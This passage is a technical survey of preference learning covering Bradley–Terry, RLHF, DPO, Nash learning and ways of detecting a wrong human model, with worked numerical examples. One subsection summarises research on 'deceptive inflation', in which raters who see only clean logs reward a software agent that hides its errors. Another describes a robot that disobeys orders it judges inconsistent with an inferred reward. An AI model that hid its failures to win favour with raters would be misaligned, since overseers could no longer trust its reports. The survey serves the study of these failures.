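How much data the learner needs also depends on which comparisons people make. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two factors, the margin (how clearly people prefer one answer to the other) and how well the comparisons connect the answers. If people never compare answers from one half of the set with answers from the other, the learner can rank each half but can't put them on a common scale.

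Pukdee and colleagues also show that developers can make the Bradley–Terry formula hold by having one language model write the "good" answers and another, independently, write the "bad" ones. The fitted reward of an answer is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good model is to write it than the bad model. An answer that the good model writes four times as often gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.4. The formula is exactly right for such data, but the reward describes the two language models, so it describes what people want only if the developers chose those models well.

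### The same assumption in RLHF and DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit the reward and then adjust the language model to maximise

average reward − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the language model's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each answer, and π_ref is the reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. The number λ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. (Most papers call it β, but it is not the rationality parameter.) The best policy under this objective is

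π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = λ log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry formula uses. Developers can then train the language model directly on people's choices. DPO has no explicit reward model, but it makes the same assumption about people as RLHF.

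Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and the reference policy writes A 20% of the time and B 80%. With λ = 0.25, the best policy writes A 93% of the time. With λ = 1, it writes A only 40% of the time, so B remains more common even though people like it less.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods pursue different objectives in cases like the second, but the algebra does not support this. If people's picks follow Bradley–Terry, the data are unlimited and the policy is flexible enough, the DPO loss is also lowest when the model writes A 40% of the time. Their condition does identify when both methods leave the less popular answer more likely, which depends on the reference policy and λ as well as on what people prefer.

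### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose three annotators compare answers A, B and C. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that no reward function can fit a cycle of three options in which each is preferred two to one over the next. A two-to-one preference requires a reward difference of log 2, so the three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.1. But the differences between any three numbers, taken in a circle, add up to zero.

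A single person can have cyclic preferences too. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. Someone might pick the shorter of two answers if they seem about equally accurate, and otherwise the more accurate one. They could then prefer a short answer to a medium one and the medium one to a long one, but prefer the long one to the short one because only that gap in accuracy is large enough to notice.

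When no reward function fits, the result of training depends on which pairs people happened to compare. Like other learners with a wrong model, this one settles on the closest fit in KL divergence, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. For the cycle above, this gives:

| Pairs that people compare | Fitted order, best first |
|---|---|
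| All three, equally often | All equal |
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B |

Any of the three answers can come first. If people compare only A with B and B with C, the learner predicts that 80% of them prefer A to C, but two thirds prefer C. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves guarantees for learning when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, with extra terms for the remaining error. It also points out that methods which can handle cyclic preferences, such as randomised sorting, in effect do without a reward model.

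Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts people's choices than a perfect predictor would, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no reward can fit, such as cycles. They argue that a more detailed representation of the answers lowers the embedding loss but exposes more cycles, so an intermediate level of detail can be best. An intermediate level was often best in their experiments, which included joke ratings, sushi preferences and comparisons of chatbot answers.

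Limited data or imperfect training are likelier reasons why an intermediate level did best, since cycles alone can't explain it. A representation that adds detail to a coarser one can still reproduce all the same rewards, so with unlimited data and perfect training its loss need not be higher. In the three-answer cycle, for example, the lowest possible excess loss is 0.057 nats per comparison whether the model treats A and C as identical or tells all three answers apart.

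### Annotators who disagree

Disagreement among annotators can affect the ranking even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. If people compare all the pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry still gives B the highest reward, about 0.3 above A.

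Dong and colleagues cite earlier work that explains why. The fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, which amounts to each answer's average win rate against the others. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, while A averages 60%. Adding C to the data therefore moves B ahead of A, even though no annotator thinks C is the best answer.

B may well be the better choice, since 40% of annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But the developers did not choose to use Borda count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this kind of training to a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for combining different people's wishes, and notes that DPO has the same problem.

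The rule also gives little weight to how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of annotators value A 2 units more than B, and 40% value B 5 units more than A. On average, they value B 0.8 units more. But if each annotator follows Bradley–Terry, together they pick A 53% of the time, so the fitted reward ranks A higher. Annotators who value B 5 units more already pick it 99.3% of the time, so valuing it 10 units more would barely change their choices.

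More comparisons also won't necessarily reveal which groups exist. If half the annotators rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second, but if the data do not record who made which choice, a learner can't tell the two populations apart. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying such groups requires rankings of three or more answers.

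### Judging decisions instead of results

Reward learning from comparisons began with short clips of behaviour, where the Bradley–Terry learner assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) and proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions.

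Suppose a taxi receives a reward of −1 for each street it drives, to account for time and fuel. In one clip it drives three streets towards the destination, and in another it drives three streets away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so a learner that assumes people choose by total reward predicts an even split. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 6 for the second, because the second taxi has wasted three streets and needs three more to get back. If people choose by regret, with a rationality parameter of 1, they prefer the first clip 99.8% of the time.

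Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's preferences better than total reward did, and that rewards learned with the regret model led to behaviour people would prefer. A learner that wrongly assumes preferences reflect total reward explains the preference for the first taxi by inferring that driving towards the destination is rewarding in itself. In a 2023 follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues argued that such a learner ends up with roughly the advantage, which is what COACH takes feedback to mean. They found that this mistake does little harm if the designer avoids a particular pitfall.

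The mistake disappears for a chatbot that gives a single answer to a prompt. The regret of an answer is the reward of the best possible answer minus its own reward. Both answers in a comparison share the same best possible answer, so the one with the higher reward has the lower regret by the same amount. The two models make different predictions when people compare incomplete pieces of behaviour, such as the first few steps of an agent's work on a long task.

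### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied a more damaging failure. Raters often see only part of what a system did and have to guess the rest.

Suppose raters judge two software agents by their logs. One succeeds at 80% of its jobs and shows an error message when it fails. The other succeeds at 60% and hides all its errors. The raters take a clean log to mean success. When both logs are clean, they pick an agent at random, and when the first agent's log shows an error, they pick the second. The worse agent therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, and training will favour hiding errors.

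Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which a system does extra work that lowers the true reward in order to impress the rater. They prove conditions under which RLHF leads to one or both. A learner that knows what the raters could see and how they interpret it can sometimes work out the true reward up to an added constant, but in other cases several reward functions remain possible.

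This failure reverses the ranking, and checking how well the model fits the raters' choices would not reveal it. In the example, Bradley–Terry can predict those choices perfectly because the raters prefer clean logs. A more flexible model of their choices would learn the same preference.

### Errors that only distort the scale

The logistic curve in Bradley–Terry is a link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. A wrong link function still does some damage, though less than a hidden error message.

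Suppose annotators follow Bradley–Terry except that they click at random 20% of the time. They will pick the better answer in 68.5% of comparisons when it is better by 1, and in 89.5% when it is better by 5. A learner that assumes the logistic curve infers differences of 0.78 and 2.14. This error shrinks large differences the most, whereas a wrong rationality parameter shrinks or stretches every difference by the same factor.

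If people compare all the answers to a prompt equally often, the learner still ranks them correctly, since a better answer wins a higher share of its comparisons. But a language model samples its answers at random, and training maximises its average reward. A risky style of answering might have a true reward that is 1 higher than a safe style's three quarters of the time and 5 lower the rest of the time. Its true average would be 0.5 lower, but its average inferred reward would be slightly higher, because the learner underestimates how bad the bad answers are.

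The ranking of individual answers can also change if people compare them unevenly. Suppose answer A is better than Z by 4, and people compare A only with Z. B is better than M by 2, and M is better than Z by 1.9, but nobody compares B with A or Z. With the same careless annotators, the learner places A 2.05 above Z and B 2.78 above Z, so it ranks B first, although A is better than B by 0.1.

### Learning without a fixed link function

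*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) keeps the assumption that people compare rewards but drops the logistic curve. It allows any increasing curve from 0 to 1, and the learner does not have to know which one is right.

One of the proposed methods scores many possible language models. For each, it works out the rewards that would make that model the best policy, finds the increasing curve that best explains people's choices, and measures how well the rewards and curve together fit the data. The method provably converges to the right policy, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the training objective can be rough and hard to optimise. Another method estimates the curve by ordinary regression and is designed so that small errors in the curve have little effect. Kallus proves rates of convergence for this method.

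The drawback is that comparisons no longer determine the scale of the rewards. Kallus avoids this problem by fixing in advance how far the policy may move from the reference policy, which makes the scale irrelevant. The learner also needs sufficiently varied comparisons among at least three answers, or it may be unable to separate the shape of the curve from the rewards. Tests on synthetic data and with Qwen3, a family of open language models, support the claim that the methods tolerate a wrong link function, though Kallus presents the tests only as a proof of concept.

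A flexible link function solves the problem of the careless annotators, but it can't represent cyclic preferences, because each answer still has a single reward. It also doesn't determine whose preferences should count when people disagree.

### General preferences and Nash learning

A general preference model directly estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another, without assigning a reward to each answer, so it can represent cyclic preferences. But without a reward to maximize, developers need another way to decide which answers the language model should produce.

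Nash learning from human feedback treats this as a game between two language models, won by the one whose answer people prefer. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If we ignore the penalty for leaving the reference policy, the solution in the three-answer cycle is to give A, B and C a third of the time each. When 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the solution is always to give A, whereas Bradley–Terry favours B. Nash learning describes the preferences more accurately, but it picks the answer that 40% of annotators rank last.

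Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, make a similar criticism. Nash learning uses only average win rates, so it can't distinguish an answer that some people love and others hate from one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. They replace the average with measures from finance that give extra weight to bad outcomes. In their experiments, this made the models safer without a statistically significant drop in win rates, as estimated by a model of human preferences.

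Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is closer to DPO in practice. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers but limits the target margin between the chosen and the rejected answer. Suppose A wins 90% of its comparisons with B. DPO's target margin is the log-odds, 2.2, and IPO's is the difference between the two win rates, 0.8. If A wins every recorded comparison, as one answer always does when people compare each pair only once, DPO's target margin is infinite and the reference policy has no effect, whereas IPO's target margin is 1.

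In effect, IPO maximises how often the language model's answers beat those of the reference policy. This needs no reward function, but it makes the best answer depend on the reference policy. In the three-answer cycle, the best answer is B if the reference policy mostly produces C, but C if it mostly produces A.

### The price in data

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse learning from general preferences and learning under the Bradley–Terry model, and find the same rates for both. If the learner collects comparisons as it goes, its total shortfall after T rounds grows only in proportion to log T. If it learns from a fixed dataset, halving the tolerated error doubles the number of comparisons needed. In earlier bounds for general preferences, the shortfall grew as √T, and halving the error required four times as many comparisons.

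Allowing general preferences increases the factors that multiply these rates. The bound for general preferences includes the logarithm of the number of candidate models that the learner considers. In the example with 100 answers, if each free parameter can take ten values, Bradley–Terry allows 10⁹⁹ candidates and the unrestricted table allows 10⁴⁹⁵⁰. The logarithm is therefore 50 times larger for the table. In practice, a neural network would not treat every pair as unrelated, so the increase is probably smaller.

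The bound for general preferences also contains the factor exp(1/λ), where λ is again the penalty for leaving the reference policy. This factor is about 22,000 when λ = 0.1, so the favourable rates are of little use for estimating how much data a lightly penalised model needs.

Wu and colleagues assume that the true preferences are among the candidates. Their results compare how efficient learning is in each setting when that setting's assumption holds, but don't show what happens to a Bradley–Terry learner when people's preferences don't fit that model. They also measure success by lost reward in one setting and by performance against the strongest opponent in the other.

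### Two chances to be right

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents DRPO, a method that uses a preference model without depending on it completely. Like IPO, DRPO aims to beat the reference policy as often as possible. The learner must therefore use comparisons between the reference policy's own answers to estimate how often a new policy would win.

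Suppose the reference policy writes long and short answers equally often, and people prefer long answers to short ones 70% of the time. A new policy always writes long answers. It is compared with a long answer half the time and wins half of those comparisons. It is compared with a short answer the other half of the time and wins 70% of those. Its true win rate against the reference policy is therefore 60%.

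1. The learner first asks its preference model for an estimate. If the model wrongly predicts an even split for every pair, the estimate is 50%.
2. It then checks the model's predictions against the recorded comparisons. Each error counts in proportion to how much likelier the new policy is than the reference policy to write the answer in question. Long answers are twice as likely under the new policy, and short ones never occur.
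3. It adds the average of these weighted errors to the estimate. In this example the average is 10 percentage points, which gives the correct 60%.

If the preference model is right, its errors average out to zero whether or not the weights are correct. If both are wrong, some error remains. For example, combining the bad preference model with the assumption that the reference policy writes long answers 80% of the time gives 56.25%.

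In general, the lasting error depends on the product of the errors in the preference model and the reference policy, so it is very small when both are small. Xu and colleagues also derive bounds for the case where Bradley–Terry holds. The bound for standard RLHF contains the reward error by itself, the bound for DPO contains the reference policy error by itself, and the bound for DRPO contains only the product of the two. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that DRPO does better in every case.

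Xu and colleagues tested the idea by deliberately making the preference model, the reference policy, or both wrong. They used computer-generated preferences between film reviews, for which they knew the new policy's true win rate was 68.1%. To make the preference model wrong, they replaced its predictions with random numbers. For the reference policy, they substituted a language model that lacked the relevant training. Over 500 simulations, the estimate was far more accurate when at least one of the two was right than when both were wrong. With both wrong, the error hardly shrank beyond 800 comparisons.

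They then trained language models to summarise online posts, using a reference policy they knew was inaccurate. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred DRPO's summaries to those of seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of cases, with the highest rate against IPO. Since IPO has the same goal as DRPO, a gap that large may reflect how well each method was tuned as well as the faulty reference policy.

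DRPO beat standard RLHF 57% of the time on dialogue data when both used the same Bradley–Terry model, which earlier work had suggested fits those data badly. With a general preference model, DRPO did best of all the methods tested on the dialogue data. On a separate set of prompts, it did about as well as versions of DPO designed for mislabelled comparisons. A language model judged all the answers, so these results show which ones GPT-4o or a similar model rates higher, and only indirectly which ones people prefer.

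## Detecting that the human model is wrong

A learner that considers every possible reward function cannot test the Boltzmann model by checking how well it fits what people do, because the model can then fit any behaviour in which each action has some chance of happening.

Skalse and Abate give the reason in a footnote to their 2023 paper. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, and give each action the value

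Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s)

Since exp(βQ) then equals π, a Boltzmann-rational person with these values would behave exactly as the real person does. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives rewards that produce these values:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the situations s′ that may come next. The argument works whatever the person's reasons for behaving this way.

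Suppose Alice, the procrastinator, has until Tuesday night to write a paper that takes one day. She writes it on Monday with probability 10%. If she doesn't, she writes it on Tuesday with probability 90%. With β = 1 and γ = 1, the formulas give a reward of −2.3 for writing on Monday, −0.1 for writing on Tuesday, −2.3 for missing the deadline and 0 for waiting on Monday. The model fits Alice's behavior perfectly by assigning her a strong dislike of working on Mondays, and observing the same behavior for another year would not change that.

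### What makes the model testable

A change of environment can expose the mistake. Suppose Alice gets a similar task with a Monday deadline. The inferred rewards for writing on a Monday and for missing a deadline are equal, so the learner predicts that she will write the paper half the time. In fact she writes it 90% of the time, because Monday is now the last possible day. Other rewards also fit her earlier behaviour, but if waiting has no reward of its own, they all lead to the same wrong prediction.

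Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a general version of this for a close relative of the Boltzmann model in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. In a single environment, some reward function always fits, and one number per situation can still be chosen freely. If the learner sees the person in two sufficiently different environments, either no reward function fits both or the reward is fixed up to an added constant. With ten situations and four actions, for example, two environments give 60 independent probabilities, but the model has only 39 adjustable numbers. So if a person follows some other rule, usually no reward function will fit both environments. The theorem assumes that the learner knows the probabilities exactly, and if the two environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the probabilities can have large effects.

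Limiting the possible rewards can make the model testable in a single environment. In the nine-day version of Alice's task, the effort was the same every day and only the reward for finishing was unknown. A Boltzmann-rational person who thought the task worthwhile would do it on any early day with a probability of at least one half. Someone who didn't think it worthwhile would be no more likely to do it on the last day than on any other. No combination of β and reward makes finishing on the ninth day more likely than about 4%, so if Alice repeatedly finishes then, the model is wrong.

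### A low β as an alarm

Robots often consider only a few features of a task, so their models can fail to fit. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the fitted β to detect when this happens.

Suppose a robot assumes that a walker cares only about distance, and one route at each junction is shorter by 1 unit. If the walker takes the shorter route 95% of the time, the best-fitting β is 2.9. Another walker, who cares only about shade, which is unrelated to distance here, takes the shorter route about half the time, so the best-fitting β is close to zero.

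Bobu and colleagues had a robot arm learn how to carry a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights on three features: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. All 19 had the same overall size, and the robot kept a joint probability over these combinations and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. If the most probable β was below a threshold for every combination, then no combination explained the person's behavior well, and the robot could stop and ask. A suitable threshold depends on the task, so they suggest calibrating it with simulated demonstrations.

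Twelve people guided the arm by hand in four tests.

| What people tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right goal and high β for 10 of the 12 |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for every goal |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some movements also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that this was the goal |
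| Keep the cup near the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all 12 |

The alarm failed in the third test because a feature the robot knew about happened to vary with the one it was missing. In the fourth, people lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once, so sensible demonstrations looked noisy. More varied demonstrations help with both problems. Bobu and colleagues also concede that a low β cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. And the more reward functions a robot can represent, the more likely one of them will fit by accident.

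They also adapted the method to corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot estimates β as

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where u is the person's push and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The number k counts the directions in which the person can push, and λ is the cost of effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so it gives a high β. Someone who tilts the cup may lower it by accident, but with far more force than lowering it required, which gives a low β.

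In a study with 12 new participants, the robot learned less from pushes with a low β. When people corrected a feature that the robot could not represent, the robot's regret was significantly lower than with a fixed β (p = 0.001). There was no detectable difference when they corrected a feature it could represent. The robot first needed example pushes for which the researchers knew what people were trying to correct.

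### Confidence that changes from step to step

A robot that only has to keep out of people's way can use β as a running measure of how far to trust its predictions. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for a small quadcopter crossing a room where someone is walking. The system assumes the person is heading for a known goal, with Boltzmann noise in their choices. After each step, it updates its probabilities for about ten values of β.

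Suppose the only two candidate values are 0.1 and 5, they start out equally likely, and a step towards the goal is worth 1 more than a swerve. A single swerve makes the lower value 71 times as likely as the higher one. A straight step favours the higher value by only 1.9 to 1, so it takes seven straight steps to undo one swerve. The actual system also lets old evidence fade, which helps confidence recover when the person becomes predictable again.

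When β is low, the predicted positions spread out over the room. The quadcopter rejects any path on which the estimated chance of a collision ever exceeds 1%, so it leaves an unpredictable person more space.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, comparing the adaptive β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. All three versions did about equally well when people walked straight to a goal the quadcopter knew. When people stepped around a coffee spill the quadcopter did not know about, the adaptive version kept further away from them and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a goal unknown to the quadcopter, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recordings, the experiment could not test how people would react to the quadcopter.

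*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extends the method to several robots and several people. It relies on falling confidence to compensate for simplifications such as ignoring how people affect each other's movements. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration for the Bayesian updates.

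For collision avoidance, the cause of a low β hardly matters. A distracted walker and one heading for a destination outside the robot's model are both hard to predict, and the robot should give both more room. An assistant has to tell them apart, because with enough data it can work out what the distracted person wants, but it can't learn a goal that its model cannot represent.

### Would the robot obey?

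Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proposed a test that is less sensitive to random mistakes. Their robot gets an order at each step, picks the reward function that makes all the orders so far most probable, and does whatever is best under that function, even if this means disobeying. After a single order, it will pick a reward function under which that order is the best choice, if there is one. A robot that knows all the relevant features should therefore almost always obey its first order.

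Suppose the robot thinks a customer cares only about price. A café sells coffees for £2, £3 and £4, and the customer orders the £3 one because it tastes best. Someone who liked saving money would have ordered the £2 coffee, and someone who liked spending it would have ordered the £4 one. The £3 coffee isn't the best choice under any weight on price, so the robot would disobey the order.

In this test, the robot obeys every order for an initial period. For each of these orders, it works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had received. If it would have disobeyed too often, it is probably missing a feature, and it goes on obeying. Otherwise it begins to act on its own estimates. In simulations with ten options at each step and an initial period of ten orders, robots that were missing features earned more reward with the test than without it, and robots that had all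 the features did equally well either way.

Random mistakes trigger the test only when the person orders something that no reward function could make best. A wrong β never triggers it, because β only rescales this robot's estimates and leaves its actions unchanged. But the test can overlook small gaps in the robot's features. When the robot chooses among ten options with random features, nine features are enough to find weights that make any given option the best, so a robot missing one feature out of ten would pass.

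### Predictive checks

A more general method is the posterior predictive check, which compares people's behaviour with behaviour simulated from the fitted model:

1. Draw a reward function and a β from the learner's posterior.
2. Simulate a person with these settings in the situations that the real person faced.
3. Calculate a summary of the simulated behaviour, such as how often the person changed their mind.
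4. Repeat this many times and see whether the real person's figure would be unusual among the simulated ones.

A summary is useful only if the learner has not already matched it by fitting the model. For the walker who follows the shade, the share of shorter routes taken is useless because the fitted β reproduces it. But suppose the walker passes the same 20 junctions on two days and makes the same choice at 19 of them. Simulated walkers with a β of zero choose at random, so they typically make the same choice at about ten junctions and match at 19 or more only about once in 50,000 simulations.

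Repeated choices can help separate noise from a missing goal. When β is low, inconsistent choices may just mean that the person is erratic, while consistent choices mean that the model is probably missing something, though it could be a habit, such as always turning left, rather than a goal.

For Alice, a good summary is the number of tasks she finishes on the last possible day. If she finished all 20 of her nine-day tasks on the last day, there would typically be only one last-day finish out of 20 in simulations from the best-fitting Boltzmann model.

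The check is lenient if the learner tests the model on the same data used to fit it. Testing on held-out data is stricter, especially if the data come from a new environment, like the task with a Monday deadline. With enough data, every human model will fail some check. Skalse and Abate note that Orsini and colleagues (2021) found detectable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard models. The size of the discrepancy and whether it could affect the inferred goal are therefore more informative than whether the failure is statistically significant.

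### Testing Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry model is easier to test because it predicts many preferences from a few rewards. If people prefer one answer to another with probability p, the log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)]. Under the model, these equal the difference in reward. Differences in reward add up, so the log-odds must too:

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C)

If people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, each preference has log-odds of 0.847. The sum is 1.695, so they should prefer A to C 84.5% of the time.

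Suppose the true figure is 60%. If a developer knew the two 70% figures exactly, about 21 comparisons of A with C would give an 80% chance of detecting the discrepancy, using a test with a 5% rate of false alarms. In practice the developer has to estimate all three figures, which takes about 65 comparisons of each pair, or nearly 200 in total. Smaller violations take many more comparisons to detect. If people preferred A to C 80% of the time, the test would need about 1,300 for each pair.

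Many datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, but a developer can still test the model by pooling many sets of three answers. Suppose a different person votes on each pair among answers A, B and C. Under Bradley–Terry, the votes are as likely to form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A as the reverse cycle, whatever the rewards are. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, and each cycle has a probability of 7.6%. If A actually beats C only 60% of the time, the first cycle has a probability of 19.6% and the reverse cycle 5.4%.

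A developer could label the answers in each set by length, from A for the shortest to C for the longest, then count the cycles in each direction. A clear imbalance would be evidence against the model. If every set resembled this example, about 90 sets, or 270 votes, would be enough to detect it. The labels have to follow a rule chosen in advance, and the test will miss cycles unrelated to that rule.

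For a dataset as a whole, the agreement cost that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2026 can serve as a measure of the misfit.

A learned ranking can be correct even when the data fail the additivity test. For example, when the annotators who click at random 20% of the time compare answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, they prefer each answer to the next 68.5% of the time. Additivity then predicts that they prefer the best to the worst 82.5% of the time, but the actual figure is 80.5%. With enough data the test would reject Bradley–Terry, even though the learner ranks the answers correctly. Conversely, data from the raters who are fooled by clean logs can pass the test even though the learner ranks the worse agent first.

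### A good fit with the wrong goal

Checks on behaviour alone cannot establish that the learner has found the right goal. The office worker prefers tea but takes coffee on 60% of mornings, so a model that wrongly infers a preference for coffee can pass any predictive check based on those mornings. As the example of the cook showed, a model can predict people better and still be worse at inferring what they want.

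Scores based on likelihood can be especially misleading. Milli and Dragan's mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted people's moves far better but did not help the robot. Mixing in just 1% of the literal model greatly improved prediction, which suggests that much of the pure pedagogic model's poor score came from a few moves to which it assigned almost no probability.

Skalse and Abate recommend examining the learned reward function itself. In Alice's case, this might well reveal the problem, since few people would believe that writing a paper is 22 times as unpleasant on a Monday as on a Tuesday. A neural network that scores chatbot answers is harder to examine because it has no short list of values to read.

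The most direct test is to assign people goals, record what they do, and count how often the learner infers the right goal. Ho and colleagues did the first two steps with the coloured tiles, and Milli and Dragan did the third with those recordings. Because the test checks the inferred goal directly, it would detect a model that predicts people's actions well while getting their goals wrong. But people may pursue an assigned goal more carefully than their own, so a learner that passes in the laboratory could still misread an office worker in a hurry.

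## Limiting the damage from a wrong human model

A failed check or a low β can show that a human model is wrong without showing how to correct it. The designer then needs a learner that does little harm even if its human model is wrong. Every way of achieving this has a drawback, usually that the learner needs more data or gets worse results when the original model was right.

### Several human models at once

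Instead of relying on one human model M, a learner can consider several and update its beliefs about the model and the reward function together:

P(M, R | behaviour) ∝ P(M) × P(R) × P(behaviour | R, M)

I-SABL does this for trainers' silence, and the learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting did it for Alice.

Adding a second model can correct the learner's mistake about the office worker who prefers tea but takes coffee on 60% of mornings. In the learner's first model, people take their preferred drink 80% of the time. Suppose the learner also considers a model in which people are in a hurry and the coffee pot is nearer, so tea lovers take coffee on 60% of mornings and coffee lovers on 90%. If both models and both preferences start out equally likely, ten mornings with six coffees give a 72% probability that the worker prefers tea. After fifty mornings in the same proportion, the odds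 are about 190 to 1 in favour of tea, whereas the first model alone gives odds of about a million to one in favour of coffee.

A learner needs little extra data to consider more models if the data can distinguish between them. In this example, each morning multiplies the odds of the right description against the closest wrong alternative by 1.11 on average. A learner that started with odds of 100 to 1 against the right description would need only about 44 mornings to reach even odds.

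The learner cannot always tell from the data which model is right. Suppose it also considers people who take their preferred drink only 60% of the time. A coffee lover of this kind behaves exactly like a hurried tea lover, so no amount of watching changes the learner's odds between the two. This is still better than being confidently wrong, because an unsure learner can ask the worker.

A mixture helps much less when every model in it is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that the learner can then fail to settle on even the closest model. They tested this on a standard statistical task, fitting a curve to points, with curves ranging from a flat line to polynomials of degree 50. The flat line was the right answer. All the models assumed that the points scattered equally everywhere, but about half the points lay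 exactly on the line and the rest scattered around it.

With 100 data points, the Bayesian average over these models was a wiggly curve that predicted badly. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, more data made the learner favour increasingly complex models. A blend of wrong models can give the data a higher probability than any one of them, so Bayes' rule keeps the blend even though it predicts the average outcome poorly. They point out that the theorems showing that a Bayesian learner settles near the closest model, including Kleijn and van der Vaart's, need stronger conditions than many people assume.

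Their experiments did not involve human models, and they say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause the same problem. But a learner that assumes one β for every choice makes a similar mistake if people answer easy questions perfectly and hard ones erratically.

### Making the evidence count for less

A learner can also keep its model and draw weaker conclusions from it. It does this by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

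P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(behaviour | R)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner learns nothing. In the example of the trainer who ignores mistakes, a learner that took silence for approval reached odds of 232 to 1 in favour of a wrong action after three silences. With η = 0.5, the odds would be the square root of that, about 15 to 1. But at this setting, a learner that interpreted silence correctly would need six silences instead of three to reach 232 to 1.

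A fixed power only delays the problem, since six misread silences bring the odds for the wrong action back to 232 to 1. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, proposed a power that shrinks as data accumulate. Their method has three steps:

1. Assume that the data are a slightly distorted version of data that would fit the model. The size of the distortion, measured in KL divergence, is unknown but averages 1/α.
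2. Ask how probable it is, for each candidate parameter value, that data from the model would lie within that distance of the observed data.
3. Approximate this probability by raising the likelihood to the power α/(α + n), where n is the number of observations.

Miller and Dunson's method counts n observations as only nα/(α + n), which never exceeds α. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether a coin is fair, but small errors in the data shift the share of heads from 50% to 51%. With enough tosses, ordinary Bayesian inference rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Miller and Dunson set α to 1,250 to tolerate a shift of about two percentage points, and the hypothesis then remains probable however many tosses there are. Their method does reject it when the share of heads is 56%.

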